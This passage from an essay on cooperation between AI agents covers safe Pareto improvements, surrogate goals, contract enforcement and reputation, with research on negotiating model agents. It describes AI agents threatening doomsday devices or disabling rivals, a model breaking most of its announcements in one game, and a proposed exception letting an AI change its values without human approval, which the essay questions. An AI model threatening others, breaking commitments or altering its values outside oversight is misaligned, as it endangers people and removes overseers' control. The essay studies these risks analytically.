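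In the repeated version, there is a fixed probability of another round after each one. Suppose a player who defects once will face defection from then on. Defecting gains the player 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if the chance of another round is 50% or higher.

If an AI system could permanently disable its rival, that chance would be close to zero. F in the honouring condition would disappear, while V would include everything the winner could do with its victory. The fig wasps that fight to the death are in much the same position. Checking afterwards whether promises were kept is also of little use, because there may be nobody left who is strong enough to punish a breach.

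DiGiovanni gives an example of this kind in which two AI agents negotiate over what values to give a more powerful successor. One demands an equal share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when the demands clash, they agree to fight for control without the device. The loser could still set it off, but it can no longer win the stake, so under the honouring condition it has no reason to. An agent that wants revenge for its own sake might set it off anyway.

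Surrogate goals depend less on future dealings between the parties than simulated conflict does. Alice chooses to burn money because it serves her slightly better than advertisements in this one dispute, whether or not she will deal with Bob again. A continuing relationship would, however, help curb her temptation to make a second threat.

### Enforcers that are strong enough

In *CoopEval*, contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models. Under a contract, the players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did. With the payoffs above, if a defector has to pay the other player more than 1, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Under mediation, players could let a third party act for them, following a plan everyone knew in advance. For instance, the third party might cooperate only if both players had delegated to it.

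This fits the English land cases, where a court could enforce the result of a fight. But the software in the experiment enforced every contract perfectly. If a real enforcer collects the payment only half the time, the payment has to exceed 2 to deter an agent, and if it collects one time in ten, the payment has to exceed 10. An agent whose principal has less than the required amount to lose will not be deterred.

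Online marketplaces can block an agent that breaks their rules, and courts can fine the company behind it. Both are far more powerful than an agent that buys office supplies. They would have much less power over an AI system that has its own hardware, money and defences, or one that works for a powerful state. Iceland's courts failed in the same way once a few families could ignore them, though this took about three centuries. If AI capabilities grow as fast as Goldstein expects, an enforcer might lose its advantage before the contracts that depend on it expire.

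An agreement that may outlast its enforcer should therefore give the loser enough to satisfy the honouring condition when S is zero. Britain's payment for the *Alabama* did this, because Britain gained a rule that protected its own ships. Outsiders who can't enforce a result can still declare who won, and a human principal may want their ruling as an excuse for accepting a loss, even if the delegate has no pride to protect.

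### Reputation without a fixed identity

A reputation deters cheating only if it stays with the cheat. In a 2001 article, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed online communities where someone with a bad record can freely return under a new name. Such a community can still discourage cheating by treating every newcomer badly for a while, so that cheats are worse off if they start again. But this also penalizes honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick suggested giving each person one permanent name in each community.

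With the *CoopEval* payoffs, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the dues would have to exceed 1. That would be a small loss for an honest agent that keeps its name for thousands of deals. A company that replaces its model every few months would owe the dues again each time, or have to persuade others to let the new version inherit the old one's record, even though that record describes a different network. Even an unchanged model's record may be a poor guide to how it will act in a different setting, since Claude Opus 4.6 kept to all its announcements in one game and broke most of them in another.

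Copies of a model make it harder to say who broke a promise. But copies with the same instructions tend to behave alike, so one broken promise is evidence about all of them. A developer with a million customers therefore has more to lose from a breach than any single agent does. Reputation should probably attach to the developer or the principal, since a company can't change its legal identity as easily as an agent can change its name.

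Agents can pass reputations on to one another. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents write messages that evaluate each other's conduct. According to a summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), such gossip can sustain cooperation when each agent reads the messages before it acts, but it relies on social reasoning the models already have from training. In *CoopEval*, however, cooperation that depended on repeated interaction fell sharply when an agent's partners varied.

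Onlookers can exclude people as well as talk about them. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) recreated a human experiment in which members of a group contributed to a common pool. People contributed more when they could gossip, and more still when they could also exclude a member. The researchers ran each version five times with 24 model agents. Gossip raised the agents' contributions, but the threat of exclusion did not raise them significantly further until the researchers added a step in which agents explicitly considered how to maximise their payoffs.

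Most people fear exclusion without any such step. Officers fought duels partly because disgrace was painful in itself, and an AI agent feels nothing comparable unless its developers build it in. The absence of that feeling weakens R, but may also remove T, the penalty for looking weak. An agent with no pride can give up a market over a burning banknote without embarrassment, although its principal may still have to explain the loss to shareholders.

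The threatener's reputation, like a secret discount on advertisements, can also change the cost of a threat in ways that Bob can't see. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this case. If hostile advertisements would cost Alice $30 in goodwill and burning money would cost her none, she would prefer to burn money even without a discount from Bob. If burning money would make her business partners think she had gone mad, she would need a larger discount.

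### Why people do not already do this

Kovarik asks why people don't seem to use SPIs if SPIs work. People are partly transparent to one another, and contracts make many of their promises binding, so he would expect people to use at least a limited version.

Kovarik's first answer is that people may use SPIs without noticing. Most shouting matches don't lead to blows, and most fights don't end in murder. But fear of the police or of losing friends could explain this restraint just as well, and he finds the question too confusing to act on. In legal disputes and politics, where the stakes are high and people reason carefully, he suspects SPIs may already exist in forms he doesn't know about.

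In business, however, competition law often forbids firms to agree on a less costly form of rivalry, because customers benefit when companies undercut each other. Firms might happily agree to stop attacking each other in advertisements, but an SPI that spared them a price war would be collusion. Many other uses of SPIs involve blackmail, and people may not want to sign an agreement that admits to it.

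Kovarik takes everyday restraint, such as shouting matches that never become fistfights, as weak evidence that SPIs will "add up to normality". He means that they will mostly restate informal methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits. He gives this a 75 per cent probability, which he calls a wild guess.

Oesterheld replied that the phrase could mean several things, some clearly false and others undisputed. He knew of no one who had made grand claims about SPIs among people, and he thought it was easy to describe fairly plausible situations in which they would matter for AI systems. He also offered his scheme with the paid lawyers, which people could try now. Kovarik accepted that exceptions like this might work, especially for one-off disputes, where clients have had little chance to learn which lawyers are most aggressive.

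Shah gave further reasons. People and institutions find it hard to make credible commitments and are not very good at acting as if they had different goals. Modern societies have also made many threats illegal, which leaves less need to soften them.

Shah's reasons explain quite well why people don't have surrogate goals, but they may not apply to AI agents, because developers can train an agent towards a new goal. The same reasons are less convincing as an explanation of why lawyers and diplomats haven't adopted token games, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld designed so that people with ordinary goals could play them under ordinary contracts. Perhaps nobody had thought of these games, or perhaps bargaining over the terms takes as much effort as bargaining over the dispute.

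### Little time to learn and early lock-out

People improved their substitutes for fighting after seeing how they failed. The Icelanders added a Fifth Court because the existing ones could deadlock, and English judges had a rule for fights still undecided at nightfall. The process was slow. About 130 years after the battle of the champions, Sparta and Argos drafted a better agreement that still didn't define victory. Goldstein worries that peace among people rests on institutions that took a long time to evolve, while engineers will build AI agents from scratch, with no particular knowledge of that history.

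Developers can run thousands of practice disputes in a day, so AI agents can fail much faster. In *CoopEval*, cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models spread. This result is more encouraging than Kovarik's caravans, where selection favoured resistance. But the mechanisms in *CoopEval* always worked as described, and developers can find only the failures that somebody has thought to include in the practice disputes.

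Developers might also rule out surrogate goals before anyone has learned how to use them. DiGiovanni calls this lock-out. In one of its two forms, implementation lock-out, an agent can no longer adopt an SPI at all. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing surrogate goals when humans can't be consulted, and thinks this exception would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, because the AI itself might have to judge whether humans could be consulted.

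In incentive lock-out, the agents could still adopt an SPI, but earlier decisions have removed their reasons to agree to one. Suppose two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can see the other's commitment until it has made its own. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but may decline to because its rival could exploit the promise by demanding more.

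The order of decisions may matter as well, since Oesterheld's argument for letting the agent decide how stubborn to be works only if the agent already has the surrogate goal. A developer who trains an agent to bargain hard and adds a surrogate goal later could find that nobody wants to use it. States make rash commitments too, but they can escape them more easily than an AI system that has made its commitment irreversible. Argentina declared the Beagle Channel award void and nearly went to war, but accepted a similar settlement after a change of government.

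DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but argues for preparing anyway, mainly because a mistake could do so much harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test when current models endorse rash commitments, and to write a checklist of warning signs for developers and their AI systems. It intends to target narrow mistakes, because a broad change to how models bargain could have harmful side effects. DiGiovanni concedes that the checklist may be of little use if most of the danger comes from agents racing to commit first.
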